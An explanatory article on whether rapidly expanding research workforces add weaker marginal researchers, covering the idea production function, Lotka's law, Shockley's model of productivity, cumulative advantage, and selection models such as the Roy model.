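# Quality of marginal entrants when research workforces expand quickly

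## What it means for a larger research workforce to be a weaker one

When a country, a company or a university enlarges its research staff quickly, the people it adds may produce less than those it already had. Output still rises, but by a smaller proportion than headcount. The effect interests economists because productivity growth has not sped up as research has expanded. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) count about six times as many researchers in the United States in 2017 as in 1960, a period when productivity growth was flat or falling. Weaker recruits are one of several possible reasons.

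Human hiring draws on a limited pool of talent. In *rebooting the singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant compared it to sampling without replacement, with each new batch of engineers worse on average than the last. Copying a trained AI model does not draw on such a pool, but it is an open question whether a research workforce enlarged by copying would avoid this decline in quality entirely or experience it in another form.

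### Average and marginal researchers

Ability here means what a person would produce with the same equipment, experience and choice of problems as everyone else. Average ability is the total ability of all researchers divided by the number of researchers. The marginal entrant is the next person who would join research if the workforce grew slightly. After joining, that person is the marginal researcher, the one who only just preferred research to other work. Ekerdt and Wu state that average ability falls whenever the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. This fall is called dilution.

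By definition, the marginal entrant can be either stronger or weaker than the average. If very able people had been staying out of research because banks paid better, higher research salaries might bring them in and raise the average. But marginal entrants can also be far below the average, since a few people write a large share of all papers (the pattern known as Lotka's law).

Suppose 100 researchers produce 10 units each, and another 100 join who produce 4 each. Total output rises by 40 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,400, while the average falls from 10 to 7, even though none of the original researchers has got worse. Output grows more slowly than the workforce, but it would fall only if the entrants took up so much of the incumbents' time that more work was lost than the entrants produced. A third hundred at 4 units each would bring the total to 1,800 and the average to 6, so the average keeps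 falling even when new entrants are no weaker than the last group. For a funder deciding whether the next recruit is worth a salary, the relevant figure is the 4 units an entrant produces, rather than the average across the workforce.

Effective research input is the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability. In the example, doubling the headcount to 200 raises it from 1,000 to 1,400, so the 200 researchers supply as much as 140 of the original average ability would.

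Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a similar term, the "effective number of researchers", for a different quantity. They divide research spending by the earnings of college-educated men, as a stand-in for researchers' pay. Ekerdt and Wu point out that dividing by average pay removes the changes in average ability that one wants to measure. Suppose that researchers earn a dollar per unit of ability. In the example, spending rises from 1,000 to 1,400 dollars and average pay falls from 10 to 7. Dividing spending by average pay gives 100 and then 200, which is the headcount. The right divisor would be the price of a unit of ability, but nobody can work that out from average pay without already knowing average ability.

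### The idea production function

Research output differs from the units in the example in two ways. New ideas build on old ones, and two people can have the same idea, in which case the second instance is worth very little. Economists put both features into an equation called the idea production function, which goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. He was repairing a class of models in which a larger research effort ought to have brought faster growth, something the record of the industrialised countries did not bear out. With ability included, and a constant left out, the function is

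dA/dt = A^φ × Z^λ

Here A is the stock of ideas. Economists usually use total factor productivity (the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for) as a proxy for it. The left-hand side is the flow of new ideas per unit of time, and Z is effective research input.

The knowledge elasticity φ describes how the existing stock of ideas affects the discovery of new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help researchers find new ideas, and negative if they make new ideas harder to find because the easy ones are already taken, which economists call fishing out. Even when φ is positive, if it is below one, the same research effort adds a smaller and smaller percentage to a growing stock, so the growth rate falls unless effort keeps increasing. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation in terms of growth rates, with an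 exponent β that equals 1 − φ, so a high β corresponds to a low φ.

The parallelisation penalty λ applies at a given moment, with the stock of ideas held fixed. Doubling the effective input doubles the flow of new ideas if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ = 0.5. Combining these two values of λ with the two groups of 100 researchers gives four cases.

| Case | Rise in the flow of new ideas when headcount doubles |
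|---|---|
| Entrants as able as incumbents, λ = 1 | 100% |
| Entrants at 4 units against 10, λ = 1 | 40% |
| Entrants as able as incumbents, λ = 0.5 | 41% |
| Entrants at 4 units against 10, λ = 0.5 | 18% |

The two middle rows are almost the same, so someone who knew only the headcount and the number of new ideas could not tell weak recruits from able ones who were getting in each other's way. This matters for published estimates of λ, since most studies measure research input by headcount or spending. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to such inputs, and they take it as a sign that research is hard to do in parallel. They also warn in the same survey that the usual corrections may not account for marginal researchers being less productive than average. Some of the measured penalty could therefore come from dilution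 rather than from the difficulty of working in parallel.

Ekerdt and Wu observe that dilution depends on the share of the labour force in research, while the penalty from λ depends on the absolute number of researchers. If a population doubles and the same share goes into research, the newcomers have the same spread of ability as the incumbents and the average doesn't change, but twice as many people can duplicate one another's work. Dilution stops once the share stops rising, while a λ below one or a low φ continues to hold down output for as long as the workforce grows.

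An economist who mistakes dilution for a low φ will forecast too little long-run growth. In Charles Jones's model, income per person eventually grows at λ times the rate of population growth, divided by 1 − φ. If λ is 1 and the population grows at 1 per cent a year, income per person grows at 2 per cent a year when φ is 0.5, but at only a third of 1 per cent when φ is −2. The forecasting error may be large if Ekerdt and Wu are right that the average ability of US researchers has roughly halved since 1960.

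### Other reasons why output per head falls

Output per researcher can fall even when every recruit is as able as the existing researchers. The simplest reason is duplicated work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that a firm can always double its output by doubling its workers and machines, whereas two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Some work also has to happen in sequence. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test each improvement, usually over several rounds. Trammell infers that today's tools put a ceiling on how much research effort anyone can use at once. This is a stricter limit than a constant λ, under which adding enough researchers could always speed up progress.

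Duplication lowers the useful output of everyone in the field, including the original hundred researchers, while dilution leaves those hundred at 10 units each. Earnings should show the same contrast. Ekerdt and Wu argue that dilution changes the spread of researchers' earnings and that duplication (a low λ) does not. In the example, everyone earns the same at first. After dilution, half earn 10 and half earn 4, whereas duplication would have cut all earnings by the same proportion. The test is a good one in principle, but pay can also spread out for reasons unrelated to ability, such as stronger competition to hire a few famous researchers. Trammell suggests a cleaner experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on one well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents start to repeat each other. If all the agents run on the same model, weaker recruits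 cannot be the cause of a shortfall.

Ideas may also be getting harder to find, regardless of who is looking. The best-known estimate, from Bloom and colleagues, is that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Dilution requires a growing workforce, but ideas can get harder to find simply because time passes and discoveries accumulate. A fall in output per researcher in a field whose staff had stayed the same in number and ability would therefore be evidence that ideas were getting harder to find.

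It is not certain that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that patents per unit of research input have been rising at firms, while firms' growth has weakened after accounting for their patenting. However, Erdil and colleagues caution that changes in patent law can change patent counts without any change in research, so the result is better evidence against a collapse in inventiveness than for a steady improvement.

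Longer training is a subtler rival explanation. Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) starts from the fact that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation must either study for longer, leaving fewer years for invention, or learn a narrower field and depend on colleagues for the rest. In Jones's example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had the architecture for the microprocessor but needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip.

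Jones found that the average team on US patents grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors between 1975 and 1999. Solo inventors became steadily less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next. Age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, but this result rests on a non-random sample, the quarter or so of inventors whose birth dates he could trace. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones 2010) reports that innovators are productive over a narrowing span of their lives.

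These effects lower output per head even when ability is unchanged, and they affect the best researchers as well as the weakest. In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge affects long-run growth much as fishing out does, so telling them apart requires data on careers rather than aggregate figures. A later start among people as able as their predecessors is evidence of the burden. Larger teams in fields with more accumulated knowledge are also evidence of it. Drug patents listed an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement device patents. Age doesn't help in comparing fields, because inventors were about 29 at their first invention in nearly every field. Jones explains that people avoid fields that would demand more years of study without more income, and specialise more narrowly where there is more to learn.

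Equipment is easier to overlook, because the equation above has no term for it. If a laboratory doubles its staff but still has only one microscope, everyone has to wait longer to use it. Erdil and colleagues give the example of software research, where progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on the number of programmers. If a shortage of equipment is the problem, output per head recovers once the equipment arrives, with the same staff. Conversely, where equipment has grown faster than staff, a decline in average ability may go unnoticed because output per head holds steady.

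Finally, a workforce that has just doubled has many inexperienced people, and much of the resulting loss disappears as they gain experience. Entrants therefore need to be compared with incumbents at the same stage of their careers, which is difficult. In the supplement to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) look at inventors' patents from the ten years after their first grant. After an adjustment for the year of the patent, inventors who started in the 2010s received over 40 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They do not attribute the whole gap to ability. Average experience differed little between the cohorts, but the data do not allow them to separate the effects of cohort, calendar year and experience completely. If the burden of knowledge has made early experience worth less, that would also lower the later cohorts'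 citations.

Measuring ability before a career begins avoids most of these difficulties. The same supplement compares scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a US aptitude test, for two cohorts of young people whom government surveys have followed since 1979 and 1997. Among those who became scientists and engineers, the later cohort's scores were lower and more spread out, while the scores of everyone else showed no such change. Inexperience, crowding and a shortage of equipment cannot explain this difference. However, the test measures general aptitude, which may not closely track the ability to do research.

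## How unequal researchers' output is, and how much of it is ability

Publication counts differ between researchers by factors of ten or a hundred. Unlike aptitude tests taken before a career begins, these counts show what people went on to produce. But the counts alone don't establish that the people who publish little are less able, or that they are the last to enter research. If both are true, average ability must fall as the workforce grows.

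### Lotka's counts

In a classic study, *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the entries under every personal name beginning with A or B in the index to *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916. Of the 6,891 chemists, 3,991 had one entry, 1,059 had two and 493 had three. He found a nearly identical pattern in a 110-page chronicle of physics up to 1900, which listed only outstanding contributions. About 58 per cent of the chemists and 59 per cent of the physicists appeared only once.

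Lotka's law, which he drew from the two lists, is that the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and 1 with ten. (Among the chemists, the figures were 27, 12 and 1.6.) Because each author with n papers contributes n of them, the group's share of all papers falls only as 1/n. Each range over which individual output doubles, such as 10 to 20 papers or 20 to 40, therefore accounts for roughly the same number of papers. Regrouping Lotka's chemists shows this.

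| Papers per author | Authors | Share of authors | Papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,991 | 58% | 3,991 | 17% |
| 2–3 | 1,552 | 23% | 3,597 | 16% |
| 4–7 | 715 | 10% | 3,645 | 16% |
| 8–15 | 383 | 6% | 4,044 | 18% |
| 16–31 | 182 | 3% | 3,932 | 17% |
| 32–63 | 56 | 0.8% | 2,442 | 11% |
| 64 or more | 12 | 0.2% | 1,288 | 6% |

The 9 per cent of chemists with eight or more papers wrote just over half of the total. The law starts to fail in the last two rows. An exact inverse-square law would put about 133 chemists at 32 papers or more, but there were only 68. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the same data and got a significantly better fit by adding a factor that lowers the predicted number of very prolific authors. The factor hardly changes the predicted number with one or two papers, but it cuts the number with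 60 by about two-thirds. He warns that in a sample this large even small departures from a formula are statistically significant.

Economists usually describe a power law by its tail exponent, α, which measures how fast the share of people above a given output falls as that output rises. A higher α means a thinner tail and less inequality. Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with exactly n papers falls as 1/n², so the share with at least n papers falls roughly as 1/n. This corresponds to an α of about 1, which is very unequal.

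In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a simpler rule, that half of the papers in a field come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total number of authors. Lotka's data on chemists do not fit this rule. It predicts that the 83 most prolific of his 6,891 chemists wrote half of the papers, but they wrote only 18 per cent. Half of the papers came from about 600 people.

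Price also claimed that eminent scientists multiply more slowly than scientists as a whole, but Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, tested this claim for American physics and rejected it. If newcomers have the same spread of output as incumbents, doubling the number of chemists doubles the number who write 32 papers or more. The square-root rule does not imply otherwise. Under that rule, quadrupling the number of authors would only double the group that writes half of the papers, but the output needed to belong to that group is not fixed. Price's claim requires newcomers to be weaker than incumbents, so it assumes dilution and cannot serve as evidence for it.

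Output looks more concentrated in recent figures than in Lotka's. Nintil, a blog on science and its funding, cites a study by Ioannidis and colleagues (2014) of the 15 million scientists who published anything between 1996 and 2011. Only 1 per cent of them published in every one of those years, but they accounted for about 40 per cent of all papers and 87 per cent of papers with more than 1,000 citations. Among Lotka's chemists, the most prolific 1 per cent wrote 16 per cent of the papers. The comparison is loose, because Ioannidis and colleagues selected people who published every year, not those who published the most. Modern papers also have many authors, and the head of a large laboratory can appear on papers that others mostly wrote. Lotka, by contrast, credited each joint paper to its senior author alone, so some junior chemists may be missing from his list.

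Concentration also depends on what one measures. *How much does performance differ between people*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the top 1 per cent account for between 4 per cent and over 80 per cent of the total, depending on the kind of work. Counts of authors also leave out everyone who published nothing. In the typical large laboratory that Zener (1968) describes, more than a third of the professional staff published no papers in four years. They may have been poor researchers or have spent their time on other work, such as building the apparatus.

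### How small advantages multiply

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who later became notorious for promoting eugenics, offered an explanation for such large differences in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. Publication rates within a laboratory were roughly log-normal (their logarithms followed a bell curve), with most people publishing little and a few publishing a great deal.

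Shockley supposed that a paper requires success at several tasks in a row. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, lists his eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with changes that the journal wants. If a person clears the first hurdle with probability p₁, the second with p₂ and so on, the publication rate is proportional to

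p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so a product of many independent factors tends towards a log-normal one. Modest differences in each factor multiply into large differences in the product.

| Success at each of the eight steps, relative to the average researcher | Output relative to the average researcher |
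|---|---|
| 20% better | 4.3 |
| 10% better | 2.1 |
| Equal | 1 |
| 10% worse | 0.43 |
| 20% worse | 0.17 |

The researchers in the top and bottom rows differ in output by a factor of more than 25, although a colleague watching them at any single task might not notice much difference. People at the top are rare because few are good at all eight skills. If the skills were independent, only one person in 256 would be above average at all of them.

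For a growing workforce, the lower rows matter most. In the earlier example, entrants produced 4 units against the incumbents' 10. Under Shockley's model, being about 11 per cent worse at each of the eight steps is enough to produce that gap. A laboratory that relaxes every hiring criterion slightly could therefore lose more than half of the output per recruit. Teamwork can reduce this loss, since a colleague who writes well can make up for one who does not. The size of the loss then depends on whether incumbents are strong where entrants are weak.

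Shockley also noticed that pay is much less unequal than output. According to the same post, the best researcher earns perhaps 50 to 100 per cent more than the average, for ten times the output or more. If that is typical, earnings vary less than ability, and studies that infer ability from pay may understate how much weaker entrants are.

Other formulas fit publication counts about as well. Zener (1970) argued that there is a limit to how good anyone can be at any one task, and found that a product of factors, each with an upper limit, fitted the publication rates of 1,539 clinical chemists better than a log-normal curve or a power law. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) notes that power laws and log-normal curves are hard to tell apart statistically. The choice of formula affects any calculation of what the next entrant would produce, because curves that give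 similar results for most authors can differ at the extremes.

The larger difficulty is that a good fit does not identify a cause. Shockley thought the log-normal pattern reflected "some fairly fundamental mental attribute". Thirty years earlier, Lotka had more cautiously warned that one can infer almost nothing about the cause of such a curve from its shape.

### Cumulative advantage

A skewed distribution can arise among people of equal ability. Suppose a young scientist's first paper happens to attract attention. She gets a better post, more money and better students, writes more papers with their help, and becomes even better known. Economists and sociologists call this cumulative advantage. The version in which fame brings further recognition is called the Matthew effect. Merton named it in 1968 after the Gospel of Matthew, which says that those who already have will be given more.

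If advantages accumulate, output should become more unequal as a cohort of scientists ages. Paul Allison and John Stewart tested this in *Productivity Differences Among Scientists* (1974) by comparing chemists, physicists and mathematicians at different stages of their careers. They found greater inequality among the older ones. Cumulative advantage would produce this pattern, but so would differences in ability that take time to show. The study also compared older and younger people at one date, so it cannot establish that output became more unequal among the same people as they aged.

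Citations to papers already in print when their author receives an honour are more informative, since the honour cannot have improved the papers. Nintil describes a study by Azoulay and colleagues of biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious and well-funded appointment. Their papers from the year before the appointment gained about three extra citations each, an advantage that shrank to about one after ten years. Papers two or more years old gained nothing. Li and colleagues (2020) found that Nobel laureates' average citations per paper fell by about 11 per cent after the prize before recovering.

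Money seems to accumulate more readily than citations. Bol and colleagues (2018) found that eight years after a Dutch grant competition for young scientists, the winners had about three times as much funding as the losers and were twice as likely to be full professors. Part of the gap arose because losers applied for less money afterwards. Nintil objects that even winners and losers close to the cut-off differed by almost a standard deviation on measures such as citations, so they may not have been equally able to start with. Together, the studies suggest that status has little effect on how a given paper is received, but that resources may substantially increase the number of papers a person can write.

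### Luck and the Q parameter

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people. They followed thousands of careers and counted each paper's citations ten years after publication. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Papers published after it were cited no more than those before it, which is evidence against a strong Matthew effect in citations.

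Despite that pattern, success did not appear to be pure chance. They tested a model in which every paper draws its citations from one common distribution and scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The citations of a scientist's best paper did not rise with the number of papers in the way the model predicted. Very successful papers also tended to come from people whose other papers did well, which should not happen if each paper is an independent draw from the same distribution.

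They therefore added a personal multiplier, Q, which stays constant through a career:

citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. A scientist with a Q of 2 gets twice as many citations from a given project as one with a Q of 1. In the model fitted to the careers, the logarithm of luck has a variance of 0.93, compared with 0.33 for the logarithm of the number of papers and 0.21 for that of Q. A paper one standard deviation above the median in luck gets 2.6 times as many citations as one with median luck. A scientist one standard deviation above the median in output writes 1.8 times as many papers as the median scientist, and one who is one standard deviation above the median in Q has a Q 1.6 times as high.

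A researcher's hit rate per paper therefore varies less than the number of papers, and both vary much less than luck. For any single paper, Q accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of citations. Over a career, much of the luck averages out and Q matters more. But even a scientist with a higher Q than 99 per cent of scientists would get only about three times as many citations from a given project as the median scientist, far below Shockley's factor of fifty. Much of the inequality in total output comes from the number of papers, which is also the factor that depends most on money, students and co-authors. The number and quality of a researcher's papers are only loosely correlated, at about 0.34 on these figures.

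*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the same division into Q and luck reproduces careers in several creative fields. It is less clear what Q measures. A well-known university, a fashionable speciality or a good network of colleagues could raise someone's citations throughout a career, and the model would count all of this as Q. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) allows a person's level to rise for a limited period, which fits poorly with a fixed trait. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that no talent parameter is necessary. In its model, scientists cite papers at random and copy references from the papers they cite. A simple version contradicts the findings of Sinatra and colleagues, but the paper argues that an upgraded version could reproduce them.

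The main sample is also selective, because it consists of people who had published for at least 20 years. Marginal entrants who left after a few papers are mostly absent, and their Q would be the most useful to know.

Evidence from before a career starts is more persuasive, since nobody has yet had a chance to build up advantages within science. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé traced people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.5 per cent more citations later. Compounded, a ten-point lead corresponds to about 30 per cent more publications and 55 per cent more citations.

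The contestants solve the problems alone, so laboratories and co-authors cannot affect their scores, although a medal may later help its winner get into a good university. The study is strong evidence that some of the difference in output comes from ability that shows early. Opportunity mattered too, because contestants from poorer countries later produced less mathematics than others with the same score. Everyone in the sample was exceptional, and the relation between ability and output may differ among ordinary researchers, from whom marginal entrants are more likely to come.

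### Whether average researchers matter

Weak recruits could still be worth having if strong researchers depend on their work. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset held that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre", a remark Dixon (1972) quotes in *Shoddy research*. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole called this the Ortega hypothesis and set out to test it with citations.

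Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, reasoned that if ordinary scientists lay the groundwork for important papers, those papers should often cite them. They took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked up the people it cited. According to Nintil, about 60 per cent of the citations went to people at nine leading departments, which employed 21 per cent of physicists. About 70 per cent went to people with at least one honorific award, who made up 26 per cent of the profession. Less important papers relied on the same elite. Of the articles that *Physical Review* published in 1963, 47 per cent were cited at most once in the 1966 index.

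The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists. They accepted that important papers cite some obscure papers, but argued that many people could have written the obscure papers, whereas few could have replaced a leading theorist such as Murray Gell-Mann. They also asked whether fame explained the pattern. In the 1961 citation index, physicists who had recently won a Nobel Prize averaged 42 citations, while those who would win one in the next few years already averaged 62.

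The test is partly circular, because highly cited authors receive a disproportionate share of citations by definition, so a list of references full of them proves little. The comparison with departments and awards is better, although eminent physicists may cite colleagues they know. Bornmann and colleagues (2010) asked a more useful question, whether top papers rely on other top papers more than average papers do. They found that this was so among papers published in 2003 in over 6,000 journals. In the life sciences, more than half of the references in the most cited 1 per cent of papers were to other papers in that group. The pattern was weaker in the social sciences.

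MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1986) pointed out that citations miss some influence, because authors often fail to cite work that influenced them or cite a later paper that absorbed it. Nintil replies that full referencing might make the distribution of citations more skewed, because authors also leave out famous work that everyone takes for granted. Turner and Chubin (1976) argued that small differences in talent, combined with luck and cumulative advantage, could produce an elite of the same size. Bornmann's larger sample does not answer this argument, because it uses the same kind of evidence. After his study with Meyer, Stephen Cole gave up the idea that physics could shrink without loss.

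Citations cannot show what would have happened without the people nobody cites, some of whom teach, maintain equipment or rule out approaches that do not work. The Coles' evidence does make it unlikely that the average paper contributes nearly as much as the best ones, but it gives no reason to think that the next recruit will write average papers.

### From unequal output to weak entrants

Lotka's figures can illustrate how much the order of entry matters. Suppose that chemistry had first recruited the 1,348 authors who wrote four or more papers, and only later the other 5,543. The average number of papers per author would have fallen from 11.4 to 3.3, and total output would have grown by only half while the workforce grew fivefold. If the same people had arrived in random order, the average would have stayed near 3.3 and output would also have grown about fivefold. The final distribution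 of papers is the same in both cases, so Lotka's law cannot be used to distinguish them.

Actual recruitment must fall between these extremes, because nobody can rank applicants by papers they have not yet written. The Olympiad scores and, less certainly, Q indicate that some of the difference between researchers is stable and that some of it is visible early. Where universities and firms select on these early differences, marginal entrants should be weaker than incumbents. But entrants can also be lucky, and they may later acquire the funding and collaborators that the most prolific researchers already have. The expected gap between a marginal entrant and an average incumbent should therefore be much smaller than the gap between an ordinary author and a prolific one.

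The order of entry also depends on what the candidates want. The Coles recognised that their proposal to train fewer physicists depended on this. They thought university departments could probably identify the best applicants, but a shrinking profession might lead some very bright people to choose other careers. Likewise, an expanding profession could attract able people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, or it could admit candidates who had narrowly missed a place before.

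## Models of who enters research next

In the simplest model of entry, there is a fixed pool of P people, everyone can see how able each person is, and the n most able do research. When n grows, every entrant is less able than every incumbent, so average ability falls. Real recruitment departs from each of these assumptions, but the model gives a benchmark for how large the fall could be.

### Recruiting in order of ability

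Suppose that ability follows a power law with tail exponent α, so that the share of the pool with ability above a is (m/a)^α, where m is the lowest ability in the pool. If the nth person has ability a, then n people out of P are at or above that level, which means that n = P × (m/a)^α. Rearranging gives the ability of the marginal researcher:

a = m × (P/n)^(1/α)

Adding up everyone's ability from the best person down to the nth (by integration) gives the effective research input, Z:

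Z = m × P^(1/α) × n^(1−1/α) / (1 − 1/α)

With a fixed pool, and ignoring duplicated work, total output therefore grows as n^(1−1/α). Average ability, Z/n, equals the marginal researcher's ability divided by 1 − 1/α, so the marginal entrant produces 1 − 1/α times as much as the average researcher, whatever the size of the workforce.

If α = 2, the marginal entrant produces half as much as the average researcher, and total output grows as the square root of headcount. Doubling the workforce therefore adds 41 per cent to output. The first entrant produces 50 per cent as much as the original average researcher, and the last produces 35 per cent as much. If α = 3, ability is less unequal, and doubling the workforce adds 59 per cent.

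| Tail exponent α | Marginal entrant's output, relative to the average | Rise in total output when the workforce doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 59% |
| 2.2 | 55% | 46% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 26% |
| 1.26 | 21% | 15% |

Adding a parallelisation penalty for duplicated work makes the flow of new ideas grow as n to the power λ(1 − 1/α). An α of 2 with no duplication therefore has the same effect as a λ of 0.5 with no dilution.

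Two of the values in the table come from economic models fitted to data. In *Tapping into Talent*, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024) model universities that offer a fixed number of PhD places to the most talented applicants. They put α at 2.2, based mainly on income inequality among Danish PhD graduates. Researchers in the model buy equipment in proportion to their talent, so less talented entrants produce less partly because they have less equipment. Unlike the simple ranking, the model also lets the number of researchers affect who enters. As more people do research, fewer are left to use the ideas in production, so research pays slightly less and some talented people choose other work.

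The figure of 1.26 is from *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019), which linked US patents to the tax records of 1.2 million inventors. In its model, people choose whether to become inventors, without anyone ranking them. Everyone could earn the same fixed wage outside research, so people become inventors if their ability would earn them more than that, and the most able have the most to gain. If inventors' income is taxed at rate τ, the number of inventors is proportional to (1 − τ)^α and total innovation to (1 − τ)^(α−1). Eliminating τ shows that total innovation is proportional to n^(1−1/α), which is the ranking formula. At a tax rate of 40 per cent there are 48 per cent fewer inventors than with no tax, but only 12.5 per cent less innovation. The missing inventors would have produced about a quarter as much each as the average inventor does with no tax.

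That estimate probably overstates dilution. An exact power law with an α of 1.26 would give the best-paid 1 per cent of inventors 39 per cent of all inventors' income, but Bell and colleagues report a share of just over 22 per cent. An α of about 1.5 would match the reported share.

### Lotka's law and the log-normal curve

The formula fails for Lotka's law, which corresponds to an α of 1, because a smooth power law with that α has an infinite average, due entirely to a few people at the very top. The exponent 1 − 1/α would be zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing.

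Adding up the output of a finite number of researchers avoids the infinity. If α = 1, the kth-best researcher produces 1/k as much as the best, so the third-best produces a third as much. The total for n researchers is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. A thousand researchers therefore produce about 7.5 times as much as the best one. A second thousand adds 0.69 times the best researcher's output, which raises the total by 9 per cent. Doubling a workforce of a million adds only 5 per cent.

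Lotka's chemists were not quite so unequal, because the most prolific wrote fewer papers than his law implies. Expanding the group from the 633 chemists with eight or more papers to the 1,348 with four or more raises headcount by 113 per cent but total papers by only 31 per cent, as if α were about 1.6. Even these figures exaggerate the likely dilution, because paper counts depend on luck and resources as well as ability.

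The result also changes if ability is log-normal, as Shockley's model of multiplied skills implies. Each doubling of the workforce then adds a smaller percentage as research takes up more of the pool, rather than the constant percentage it adds under a power law. The figures below use an assumed standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm of ability, so someone one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as able as the median person.

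| Share of the pool in research before doubling | Rise in total output |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 65% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 10% | 45% |

A profession that employs 1 per cent of such a pool behaves as if the pool followed a power law with an α of 3, and one that employs 10 per cent behaves as if α were only slightly above 2. An estimate of dilution from a small, elite field may therefore understate the dilution in a large one.

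### When selection is noisy

In practice, universities and firms rank applicants by grades, references, interviews and early publications, which predict research ability imperfectly. If research ability is log-normally distributed, selection scores are normally distributed, and the correlation between the score and the logarithm of ability is r, then average ability rises with the score as it would under a perfect ranking of a pool whose spread in log ability is r times as large. With a correlation of 0.5, expansion therefore dilutes average ability by the same proportion as it would under a perfect ranking of a pool with half the spread.

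| Correlation of the test with ability | Average ability of the top 1% by score (pool average = 1) | Average ability of the top 2% | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 0.75 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 77% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Dilution is smaller when the test is less closely linked to ability, as in the lower rows, because fewer of the best people were selected in the first place. If a profession chose its members by lottery, expansion would cause no dilution, but its average researcher would be only a ninth as able as under a perfect ranking.

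Bell and colleagues consider a version in which applicants are uncertain about their returns. An inventor's return is her ability multiplied by her luck. She knows her ability when she chooses a career but learns her luck only later, so only ability can affect her choice. When luck accounts for 90 per cent of the inequality in returns and inventors do not mind risk, a 40 per cent tax reduces innovation by 70.5 per cent. The model's formulas then imply about 82 per cent fewer inventors, so those deterred by the tax would have produced about 86 per cent as much as the average inventor without the tax.

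With fully known ability, the corresponding figure was about a quarter. Yet Bell and colleagues set both versions to produce the same unequal distribution of income, with an α of 1.26. An economist therefore cannot infer dilution from the distribution of output or income without knowing how much of it people could have foreseen. Inventors tend to produce their most cited patents in their forties, long after choosing a career, which suggests that people can foresee only part of it.

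### Choosing by comparative advantage

In the Roy model, which goes back to a 1951 paper by the economist A. D. Roy, each person compares what she could earn in research with what she could earn elsewhere. The people who enter first have the greatest comparative advantage in research, meaning they are the best at it relative to other work. They need not be the best researchers, because able people may also be good at other things.

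Suppose two countries each have three people, Anna, Ben and Clara. In both, Anna is the most able at everything and Clara the least. In one, people differ mainly in how good they are at research, while the other has a large financial sector that rewards ability very highly.

| | Research output, ordinary country | Earnings elsewhere, ordinary country | Research output, financial centre | Earnings elsewhere, financial centre |
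|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Ben | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Clara | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

As pay per unit of research output rises, people join in order of their research output divided by earnings elsewhere, highest first. In the ordinary country, Anna joins first, then Ben, then Clara, and average output falls from 30 to 21 to 16. In the financial centre, Clara joins first and Anna last, so average output rises from 8 to 9 to 10.

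Ekerdt and Wu give the general condition for log-normal abilities. Let σ_R be the standard deviation of the logarithm of research ability, σ_H the same for ability in other graduate work, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then:

- entrants are weaker than incumbents if σ_R > ρσ_H
- entrants are stronger than incumbents if σ_R < ρσ_H

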